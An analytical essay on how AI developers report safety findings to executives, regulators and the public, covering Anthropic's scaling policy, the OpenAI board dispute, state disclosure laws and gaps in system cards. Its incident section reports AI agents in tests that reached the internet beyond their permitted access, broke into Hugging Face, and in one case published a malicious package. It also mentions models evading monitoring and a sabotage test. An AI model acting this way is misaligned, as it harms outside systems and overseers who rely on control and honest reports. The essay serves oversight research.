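Colleagues provide some protection against a slanted report. Anthropic commits to sharing each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. An author who misstates a test result must expect the people who ran the test to notice, which makes lying riskier. But those colleagues may also own shares, and they can't point out a missing result if nobody looked for it.

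A boss can discourage yes-men by keeping her opinion to herself until she has the report. That remedy was not available under Anthropic's earlier policy. The company might have had to stop developing new models if one crossed a high enough capability threshold, so anyone who read the policy could work out which finding the chief executive would prefer without a hint from him.

How easily errors can be discovered depends on what the report is about. Outsiders can attack a model's safeguards once the model is on sale. One researcher commented on Karnofsky's post that his team had bypassed Anthropic's biological weapons filters with about 40 hours of work. The team reported the flaw to Anthropic, which fixed it. An evaluator who exaggerates the strength of such filters therefore runs a real risk of embarrassment.

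Errors about a model's dangerous abilities are much harder to expose. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that it has more powerful models by the time such studies finish. In the earlier safety-margin example, a one-in-four chance of exposure was enough to stop the evaluator from calling a bad system good. The chance that anyone will prove a capability assessment wrong before the evaluator's next pay review is probably lower.

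The models assume that reporters care only about pay and promotion, and of their assumptions this one fits AI developers worst. Many people join these companies because they worry about dangerous AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong and often criticises Anthropic, estimated in the same comments that almost half of all AI safety talent works there. We expect people with this worry to give warnings more readily than a telecoms sales manager would, but Karnofsky's account suggests that their concern for safety can also make them less candid.

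### The pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He complains about the thresholds that came after ASL-3. One covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction, and another covered models that could dramatically speed up AI research. People at Anthropic generally understood that, at those levels, the company would have to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers.

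Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would reach such thresholds within two years. He writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track. But he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

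A commenter called aysja replied that this pressure should cast serious doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself. Karnofsky answered that he meant psychological pressure, the kind people feel when admitting a mistake, and not pressure from executives. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but less for predicting what people will report. A yes-man will agree without being ordered to, as long as he knows what answer would suit the person who reads his report.

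Karnofsky also thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would be bad for the world. He expected competitors to treat it as an opportunity and the public to see the company as alarmist. Someone who held that view would have had an unselfish reason, as well as a selfish one, to conclude that a model fell short of the threshold. The adviser in Che and colleagues' model similarly shades his advice because he dislikes what his superior will do with an honest answer. Hiring people who care more about safety wouldn't solve this problem if they believed the required response would make the world less safe.

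His testimony deserves some weight because he saw the assessments from inside, and it is embarrassing for a company when a senior employee admits to this kind of pressure. But he had been pushing for the new policy since February 2025 and used the pressure as one of his arguments, so he also had a reason to emphasise the pressure. His opinion that no call was unreasonable may also be biased, because he was under the same pressure as everyone else.

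A series of individually reasonable judgments can add up to a biased record. Suppose evaluators assess ten borderline models, each with a 50% chance of having crossed a threshold, and conclude every time that the model hasn't. We should expect about five of those conclusions to be wrong, and if the cases are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.1%. To detect this bias, an overseer would have to look at how evaluators resolve doubtful cases in general.

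Anthropic made one borderline decision public on 10 February 2026, when it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to do all the work of a junior, remote researcher at the company. It said it could rule this out only with uncomfortably subjective assessments. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold and the one above it with a single threshold, which Williams and Freund identify as the higher of the two.

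Before it removed the line, Anthropic had published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, although its policy required such an analysis only for models that had crossed the line. It had promised these reports when it launched the previous model, so that less would depend on the subjective judgment. A sceptic could still say that Anthropic removed the line just as it was about to reach it, but publishing the report is some evidence of good faith, though it doesn't show whether the judgment was right.

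Sincere overconfidence may also have played a part. Habryka recalls telling Anthropic employees for years that they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers, and says nearly all of them dismissed him. Some told him to defer to the company's head of security. According to Karnofsky, that level of security was out of reach without something close to a pause. If Habryka remembers these conversations correctly, the employees didn't believe the bad news, so they weren't hiding it from him, and changing the penalty for reporting it would not have helped.

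### Making candour cheaper

Version 3.0 weakened the requirement for Anthropic to pause if it finds that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic now has to explain in its Risk Reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risk. Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest in these reports, because an alarming conclusion no longer forces the company to take actions its leaders consider unreasonable.

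He also says he wouldn't have been excited to work on such reports under the old policy, because writing them would have meant constantly arguing that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough. Levitt and Snyder's model supports the general idea, because a principal who reacts less drastically to warnings can pay less to get them. Honest reporting wasn't the only reason for the change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) stresses that one company's pause could leave the world less safe if the developers with the weakest protections continued.

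Some findings still create obligations for the developer. If Anthropic concludes that a model could automate its AI research, it must get external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on that model. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can drop that promise once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Executives who want to avoid a delay therefore still have a reason to judge that a model can't automate the research, or that a competitor is close behind. This incentive is weaker than before because the promise applies in fewer situations.

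Williams and Freund prefer the new policy on balance, but they doubt that a Risk Report can have the same effect as a pause. They think a company that stopped development would credibly signal that it took the danger seriously, and might push governments or competitors to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies deployment. According to aysja, the change effectively removes the consequences and leaves Anthropic free to deploy very unsafe models.

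The disagreement is partly about numbers nobody has. Suppose 100 models eventually cross a dangerous threshold. Under a strict policy, evaluators admit that a model has crossed it in only 20 cases, and a pause prevents all the harm those 20 models would have done. Under a milder policy, they admit it in 80 cases, but the company only improves its safeguards. The milder policy prevents more harm if the better safeguards prevent more than a quarter of the harm a pause would have prevented, since a quarter of 80 is 20.

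The comparison also depends on whether the company would have paused. If it would have paused only half the time, the strict policy prevents the harm from 10 models, and the safeguards need be only one eighth as effective as a pause. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, partly because of the old policy's escape clause. Habryka objects that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If he is right, outsiders had been misled about the company's intentions, regardless of what evaluators were telling their superiors about the models.

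Both sides agree that the new system relies heavily on self-assessment. Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so Williams and Freund describe it as "grading its own homework". Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy's text forces a Risk Report to be good. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and pressure those that write poor ones.

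He also gives a reason to think a report can matter without a formal penalty. After Anthropic wrote up its case for the ASL-3 safeguards, staff who were considering a change to them often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. The people writing the document also had to collect information from many teams, which showed them where the safeguards were weakest. This is one employee's impression, but in his account information reached people who could use it, which the old thresholds had put at risk.

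### What OpenAI's directors were told

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". This is the clearest public accusation that an AI company's leader misinformed his board. Altman returned within days, after staff protested.

Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher who was one of the directors behind the dismissal, gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She also said Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they had practically no way to know how well those processes were working.

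OpenAI's reply relies on an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required them to remove him. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

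The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board can lose trust in a chief executive because he misinforms it about safety processes, even if it doesn't believe that any particular product is dangerous. So the published summary doesn't show that Toner's claim is false. Her claim also doesn't show that Altman meant to mislead anyone, because a chief executive can be wrong about his own company's procedures.

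#### Testimony under oath

More evidence emerged in 2026, when a federal court in California heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded the company and now owns a competitor, accused it of betraying its non-profit mission. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said this was incorrect. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

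In Murati's account, false information passed down from the chief executive to someone who worked for him, whereas in most of the theoretical models it passes up from people who know to people who decide. This could be worse for the board than an inflated report. If an AI model skips the review, the reviewers will have no findings to give directors who later ask for them.

Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, said that the board had expressed extreme concern about the release of ChatGPT without adequate communication, according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Former directors also criticised Altman for resisting oversight. Adams and Ferreira predict such behaviour when a chief executive values control and expects a board to use information against him. The lack of communication would also fit a simpler explanation, that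 the company considered ChatGPT a minor release and nobody thought to tell the directors.

Courthouse News reports that former directors and an employee said they had raised concerns about safety processes while the company was restructuring. The directors therefore knew enough to worry, but if Toner is right, they couldn't find out whether the worry was justified. An overseer in that position has lost information even if she doesn't believe what the chief executive tells her.

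Several of the witnesses had something at stake. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Toner has her own decision to defend. Musk's lawyers wanted to discredit Altman, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how they cross-examined him about his credibility, citing what Murati, Toner and others had said. OpenAI and Altman wanted to win the lawsuit. The threat of a perjury charge makes witnesses less likely to invent a story, but they may still misremember conversations from years earlier.

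Other testimony from the trial is weaker evidence than it sounds. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, testified that a board could not accept such conduct. But Piedmont Exedra reports that he was assuming the facts Musk's side hoped to prove, and gave no opinion on whether they were true.

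The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict doesn't show whether the jurors believed Murati about the safety board. Murati stated under oath that Altman misinformed her, and Toner has claimed that he misinformed the directors. Whether he did so, and whether he knew his statements were wrong, remains contested.

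### When Anthropic acted on an unwelcome result

Unwelcome results sometimes reach a company's leaders and change what it does. In May 2025 Anthropic had no proof that its newest model was dangerous, but it adopted the ASL-3 protections once it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. It probably would not have done so if its evaluators had always reported whatever made a launch easiest, because the protections burdened the business. Filters sometimes block harmless requests, staff had to handle customers' requests for exemptions, and many teams with other priorities had to help build and maintain the system.

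Crossing the ASL-3 threshold meant a lot of work that people thought they could do, while crossing the higher thresholds might have meant stopping. Karnofsky describes urgency and focus in the first case and distorting pressure in the second, as we would expect if candour depends on how the company will respond. The comparison is informative because the company and the policy were the same in both cases. But it rests on his description of both, and staff may also have found the higher thresholds harder to assess.

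### Why there is no rate of distortion

We can't use these cases to estimate how often leaders at AI companies hear bad news, because the cases became public by different routes. The accusations against Altman came out because the board dismissed him and Musk sued, whereas Anthropic chose to announce ASL-3.

Suppose evaluators at several companies produce 200 unwelcome findings, report 180 of them candidly and suppress 20. The true suppression rate is 10%. The table shows how different that rate could look to outsiders.

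| What becomes public | Suppressed cases known | Candid cases known | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 suppressed, 1 in 45 candid | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| 1 in 20 suppressed, 1 in 5 candid | 1 | 36 | 3% |

Lawsuits and resignations make biased reporting look more common, while companies that publicise their own caution make it look rarer. We can't correct for either effect because we have only a handful of cases and don't know how likely each kind was to become public.

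The cases also concern different things. Murati and Toner spoke about a chief executive's statements, whereas the ASL-3 decision was a company's response to its evaluators' findings. Karnofsky described a pressure but denied that it had changed any result beyond what was reasonable, so his account can't be counted as a case of either distortion or candour. A real estimate would require comparing a random sample of internal test results with what evaluators told the executives and what the executives told the board.

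## What AI developers tell regulators and the public

Unlike a developer's executives, regulators and customers usually can't ask to see the transcripts behind a safety report they doubt, so they depend on what the law requires developers to report and what developers choose to add.

California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. Most of the duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and earn over $500 million a year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction,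 carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or evades control.

When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company. These are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets.

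New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats much of California's wording, but it requires the state to agree to any change in the three-month schedule.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Developers of models above it must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice also send the office a report on each model, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable.

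A reader can check some of this information but not all of it.

| What the developer reports or leaves out | Can the reader check it? |
|---|---|
| "The remaining risk is low", "our safeguards are adequate" | No, because these are judgments and the reader sees only a summary of the reasons |
| Restrictions on use, scores on public tests, the role of outside evaluators | Partly, by using the model, rerunning the test or asking the evaluators |
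| Abandoned test runs, tests outside the framework, incidents the developer considers too minor to report | No, and the reader doesn't know whether they exist |

One system card can contain all three types of reporting in the table. The first row is cheap talk, and the second is close to verifiable disclosure. The third is the case Dye describes, in which a reporter with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

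The laws help readers somewhat with the third row. If a developer's framework commits it to test for biological weapons risks, readers can ask why it reports no such result for a new model, much as a trial register lets doctors ask about a missing trial. But the developer writes the framework, so it decides how specific those commitments are. A developer that redacts part of a document must also describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, so readers at least know that something is missing. It must keep the original for five years.

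Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. In Kartik's terms, the ban raises the cost of lying, but mainly about facts that someone could later establish.

### When it pays to sound worried

In most of the models so far, the reporter wants the system to look safe. But a developer may gain by exaggerating the danger if a regulator charges it based on the beliefs it reports.

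*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that can sell an AI system to everyone at once or test it on a limited group first. The system may harm people who don't use it, for instance by making fraud easier. The developer expects less of this harm than the regulator does, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs.

Economists' usual remedy for harm to outsiders is a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm. An example with three households and one developer shows why it fails here. A licence sells for 11. The regulator expects each licence to do harm worth 3 to every household and to the developer, which is exposed to the consequences too. The total harm is 12, more than the price, so nobody should sell the licence. The developer expects harm of only 1 to each of the four.

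| Tax on each licence | What the developer expects to pay | What it expects to gain by selling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| The actual harm to households | 3 | 7 |
| The harm to households that the regulator expects | 9 | 1 |
| The same, plus 2 to correct for the developer's optimism | 11 | −1 |

Only the last tax stops the sale. Let *N* be the number of households, *S* the harm to each that the regulator expects and *D* the harm that the developer expects. The corrected tax is *NS* + (*S* − *D*), so a developer that sells at price *p* expects to gain

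*p* − *D* − *NS* − (*S* − *D*) = *p* − (*N* + 1)*S*.

The developer's own belief cancels out, and it faces the same loss of 1 that the regulator expects for society as a whole.

But the regulator needs to know *D* to set the tax, and only the developer can supply it. If the developer claims to expect a harm of 3, the correction disappears, the tax falls to 9 and selling becomes profitable again. So the developer overstates the harm it expects. An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), points out that a developer could even overstate it enough to receive a subsidy instead of paying a tax.

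A regulator that is sure a system does more harm than good can stop developers from selling it by taxing away the whole price, without asking them anything. Regulating a trial period is harder because the best number of users is somewhere between zero and everyone. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm but also exposes more people to it. Suppose the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users. An optimistic developer that values the information, relative to the harm, 1.5 times as highly as the regulator does will want a trial 2.25 times as large. The regulator would have to tax each developer differently to correct this, but it can't tell the optimists from the pessimists, so a single tax rate can get the size of trials right only on average.

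Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator can get the best possible outcome in their model without relying on the developer's beliefs. It limits the size of the trial, then uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it. In the earlier version, where the developer also chooses how novel the system is, the developer may still choose one that is too risky. The regulator would like to threaten to ban such a system, but once the system exists and the trial goes well, the regulator has no reason to carry out the threat.

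The solution relies heavily on everyone seeing the trial's results. AI developers run and report many of the tests themselves, so a regulator who stopped asking for their beliefs would still have to rely on their reports. None of the three laws taxes a developer according to its stated beliefs, so the model doesn't explain what is in today's system cards. It does show that regulators should expect developers to express more pessimism if doing so is profitable.

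### Results that don't explain the conclusion

Developers publish many test results, but it can be hard to see how they get from those results to their conclusions. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its new model, o3. The model matched or beat human experts on three and scored so high on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was close to its limit. OpenAI still concluded that o3 fell short of its High threshold, but it didn't explain why or what result would have led to a different conclusion.

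An outsider might be able to check a model's test score, but can't check the step from that score to "not dangerous" if the developer never stated a rule for it. If a developer always waited until after the test and then set the danger threshold above the model's score, it would reach the same conclusion for every model, and readers would learn only from the score.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies and produced a checklist of what a good report on chemical and biological tests should contain. The items include a sample question, how the developer got the best performance out of the model, how humans did on the same test, and what result would overturn the conclusion. Where details would be dangerous to publish, they recommend that the developer show them to an independent body and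 include a statement from it. The checklist does not assess the quality of the tests themselves.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time. For most tests, two of the three analysts scored the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also gave the companies a chance to object.

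Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. No report met the other seven. None included a sample question or full details of how the developer elicited the model's performance, and none stated concretely what would prove its conclusions wrong. The best description of a single test met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report, and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

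Some of the gaps changed how dangerous a model appeared. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that the model did better than the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Without these scores, readers of Google's report would have seen a modest improvement over the previous model but not that the new model was about as good as the experts.

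OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The version OpenAI used was probably too easy to show that o3 was better. But SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI can't have ignored that advice.

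#### Before safeguards or after them

Developers can test a model before they add safeguards, to learn what it can do, or afterwards, to learn what it will do for a malicious user. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most companies reported only one kind of test. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported test results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but not how well the finished models resisted misuse. Google did the reverse for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

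Bowen and colleagues then ran their own tests on four models. They used questions to measure each model's knowledge of chemistry relevant to weapons and rewrote those questions as requests an attacker might make.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
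| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Someone who saw only the first column of results would think GPT-4o and o1 equally risky, and someone who saw only the second would think o1 no worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 would be more useful than Gemini 1.5 Pro to an attacker who got past its safeguards. These measurements are rough because Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards. All four models are also now old.

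Not all the omissions favoured the company. Anthropic reported only the results from before safeguards were applied, which showed its models at their most dangerous but left readers unable to judge how well the safeguards worked. Reporting only the results with safeguards in place would have made the models look safer than they might prove to be.

#### What has changed since

These counts come from reports on older models, and current system cards differ in some ways. Californian law now requires the largest developers to summarise their assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Some developers also publish more of the evidence against themselves. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical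 or biological weapons. Because the card includes the finding, readers can weigh it and disagree with the judgment. Showing whether reports in general have become more complete would take a new count like Reed and colleagues', since this is only one card.

The laws also leave out many smaller developers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download and modify. Nearly all had a model card, and 75% had fields about safety. But the researchers found that many safety sections were general disclaimers that didn't describe any tests. They measured the depth of the cards by counting keywords, so a disclaimer could count as much as a test result.

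They also found practically no relation between how often people downloaded a model and how much safety information its card contained. The amount of information depended instead on which company had made the model. Unravelling requires people to treat silence as bad news, and those choosing a model to download don't seem to do so.

### Haste, weak methods or distortion

These studies show that some information didn't reach readers, and that omissions like Gemini's missing human scores may have misled them. None of the studies shows that a developer published something it didn't believe. We would need to know what the evaluators thought before we could call the reports inflated.

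Haste could plausibly explain many of the gaps. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, which put many teams and outside evaluators under intense time pressure. If developers were hiding bad results, we would expect them to leave out whatever looked worst. Some of the gaps were more random than that, as we would expect if developers were short of time and had no agreed format. For example, Google gave margins of error for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite.

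The gaps common to all three reports are harder to explain by haste, since stating what score would change a conclusion takes only a sentence. A developer may omit that sentence to keep the freedom to interpret a bad result later. It may also not know the answer, because nobody has established how a score on a biology test translates into help for a real attacker. The omission alone is not evidence for one reason over the other.

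Weak elicitation is a separate problem that can have a large effect on reported scores. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks, though Anthropic cautioned that the two scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 for a model on similar work, counting one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

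DeepMind's correction is evidence against deliberate distortion, because it made the model look more capable in the company's testing for dangerous capabilities. But teams may question reassuring results less often than alarming ones, so other errors that understate dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

Comparing how a company runs its safety tests with how it runs the tests it advertises could help distinguish haste from self-interest. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried several variants of a model on a general benchmark to get a good score, and suggest that similar problems could arise with safety tests in future. If a company gave a model ten attempts at a task that impresses customers but only one at a task that worries regulators, lack of time wouldn't explain the difference.

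### Incidents, and when outsiders hear about them

Developers control how and when they run their tests, but an incident may involve an outside party who can disclose it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet, found exposed login details and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that no human directed the attack.

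Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Since OpenAI apparently didn't know about its role before then, a rule against concealment wouldn't have made it report earlier, though better monitoring might have.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems after Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. Anthropic announced three of the incidents at the end of July and explained that it had set up the tests incorrectly. The tests dated back to April.

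Other disclosures in 2026 also came late. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Google confirmed only in September, after a press report, that a breach had occurred during a test in May. The dates alone don't show why a company waited. It may not have noticed the breach, it may have been investigating, or it may have hoped that nobody would ask. To find out which, a regulator would need to know when someone at the company first learned of the incident and whom they told.

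#### What counts as an incident

American state law may not have required developers to report any of these events. California and New York both define a *critical safety incident* as one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm.
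- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody doesn't meet the first or third definition, and would have to be part of an enormous incident to meet the second. The fourth might cover agents that hide from their developer's monitoring. But the developer is the first to decide whether the agents deceived it, whether the test was designed to provoke the deception, and whether the risk is materially higher. A company could decide each of these questions in its own favour without lying.

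The EU's code of practice is broader. It asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of it, even if nobody is hurt.

The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. If a company reviews its test logs every three months, an incident will be about six weeks old on average before the 15 days begin. A company that never checks for incidents may never have to report one, which is another case where a duty to disclose can discourage people from looking for problems.

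New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), that period starts when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A company therefore can't gain time by putting off a formal decision, but it could still do so by not looking for incidents.

Even when a developer reports an incident, the public may learn little. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Each state will publish anonymous, combined information once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a description of an attack can help other attackers, but readers won't be able to compare companies.

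Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that disclosed incidents are a selected sample, so the company that discloses the most may have the worst controls or the most thorough searches. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is an exception. In July 2026, the institute recorded unauthorised actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. We can calculate that rate because the institute also reported the runs in which nothing went wrong.

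### Declaring that a model is dangerous

Developers have several times announced that a model had crossed, or might have crossed, a dangerous threshold. They would hardly ever do this if they always made their models look safer than they are. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without proof that it needed them. In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached its High threshold for cybersecurity. In September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

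Part of the explanation is that the companies changed what they had to prove. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If the rule is to declare a crossing only when it is more likely than not, he can honestly decline to declare one. If the rule is to declare one unless he is at least 90% sure that the model is below the threshold, he has to declare it unless he lowers his estimate to 10%. The second rule makes declarations more common even if evaluators are no more honest than before. Evaluators may still be tempted to understate the risk, because one who puts the chance at 12% can avoid a declaration by lowering his estimate only slightly, to 10%.

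Commercial gain could also explain some declarations, since the Critical label may have helped to sell Astra. But OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so OpenAI can't yet sell most customers the ability it announced. It plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak, so the declaration could still help sales later.

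The safeguards cost money too. Suppose computing takes 50 of every 100 that a company earns, and extra monitoring raises that cost by 20%, the figure Constantin gives for OpenAI. The company then has 40 left of every 100 instead of 50. It would have to sell a quarter more to make up for the monitoring, and more still if customers leave because the model refuses their requests. The label might attract that much business, especially if investors also reward it, but we can't assume so.

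The Astra declaration came less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would have been awkward for OpenAI to then claim that its next model was only moderately good at hacking. Users and outside researchers would also have discovered the model's abilities soon after release. The declaration may therefore show that cyber abilities are hard to hide rather than that OpenAI is unusually candid.

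Anthropic's 2025 decision to apply the protections to Claude Opus 4 is harder to explain by self-interest. Hardly anyone will pay for help with biological weapons, although drug companies do want a model that is good at biology. No public disaster had forced the company to act, and nobody was likely to prove it wrong if it had kept quiet. However, it released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without the protections, and reported that this model was below its thresholds of concern without making clear how it had drawn the line.

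## Outside checks on AI developers' reports

Readers can't tell from Anthropic's own report whether the company was right to treat Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 differently. Someone outside the company would have to punish false statements, repeat the tests, read the unpublished evidence or hear from the staff.

### Penalties for false statements

California's and New York's bans on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk raise the cost of lying in Kartik's model, but only if someone can prove a statement was false. Suppose a false safety report would let a developer release a model early and gain $50 million, and prosecutors would have a 5% chance of proving the report false. The penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to make the lie unprofitable. If the lie concerned something in the company's records, such as whether it ran a test, the chance of proof might be 50%,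 and a penalty of just over $100 million would be enough.

Penalties are least effective against misleading statements of judgment. To punish a developer for writing "we consider the risk low", prosecutors would have to show that it didn't believe this or had no reasonable basis for it. Heavy penalties can also stop a developer from lying but leave the overseer knowing less, because the company's lawyers will prefer vague sentences that nobody can prove false.

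Lawsuits can also make internal evidence public, as Musk's did with Murati's testimony. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but if the case goes ahead, the state may be able to compare what OpenAI's staff knew with what the company reported. That prospect could deter other companies from making false reports, but the comparison would come too late for anyone who had already relied on a false report.

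### A list of every test

In Dye's model, developers can hide bad results because readers don't know which results exist. A law could remove that uncertainty by making developers register each safety test before running it and later report what happened.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 shows what such a list might reveal. Sabotage here means that the model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. One test measured whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never notice. In an early version of the report, Anthropic explained that it hadn't managed to draw out the model's best performance and had no confidence in the results, but it left out the score. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit asked about the score and learned that it was low, whereas a suspicious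 reader would have guessed that it was high.

METR also learned that an automated scan of the model's training tasks, which looked for incentives to seek power, had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand, which largely reassured METR. Without a list, an outsider wouldn't have known to ask about the gap.

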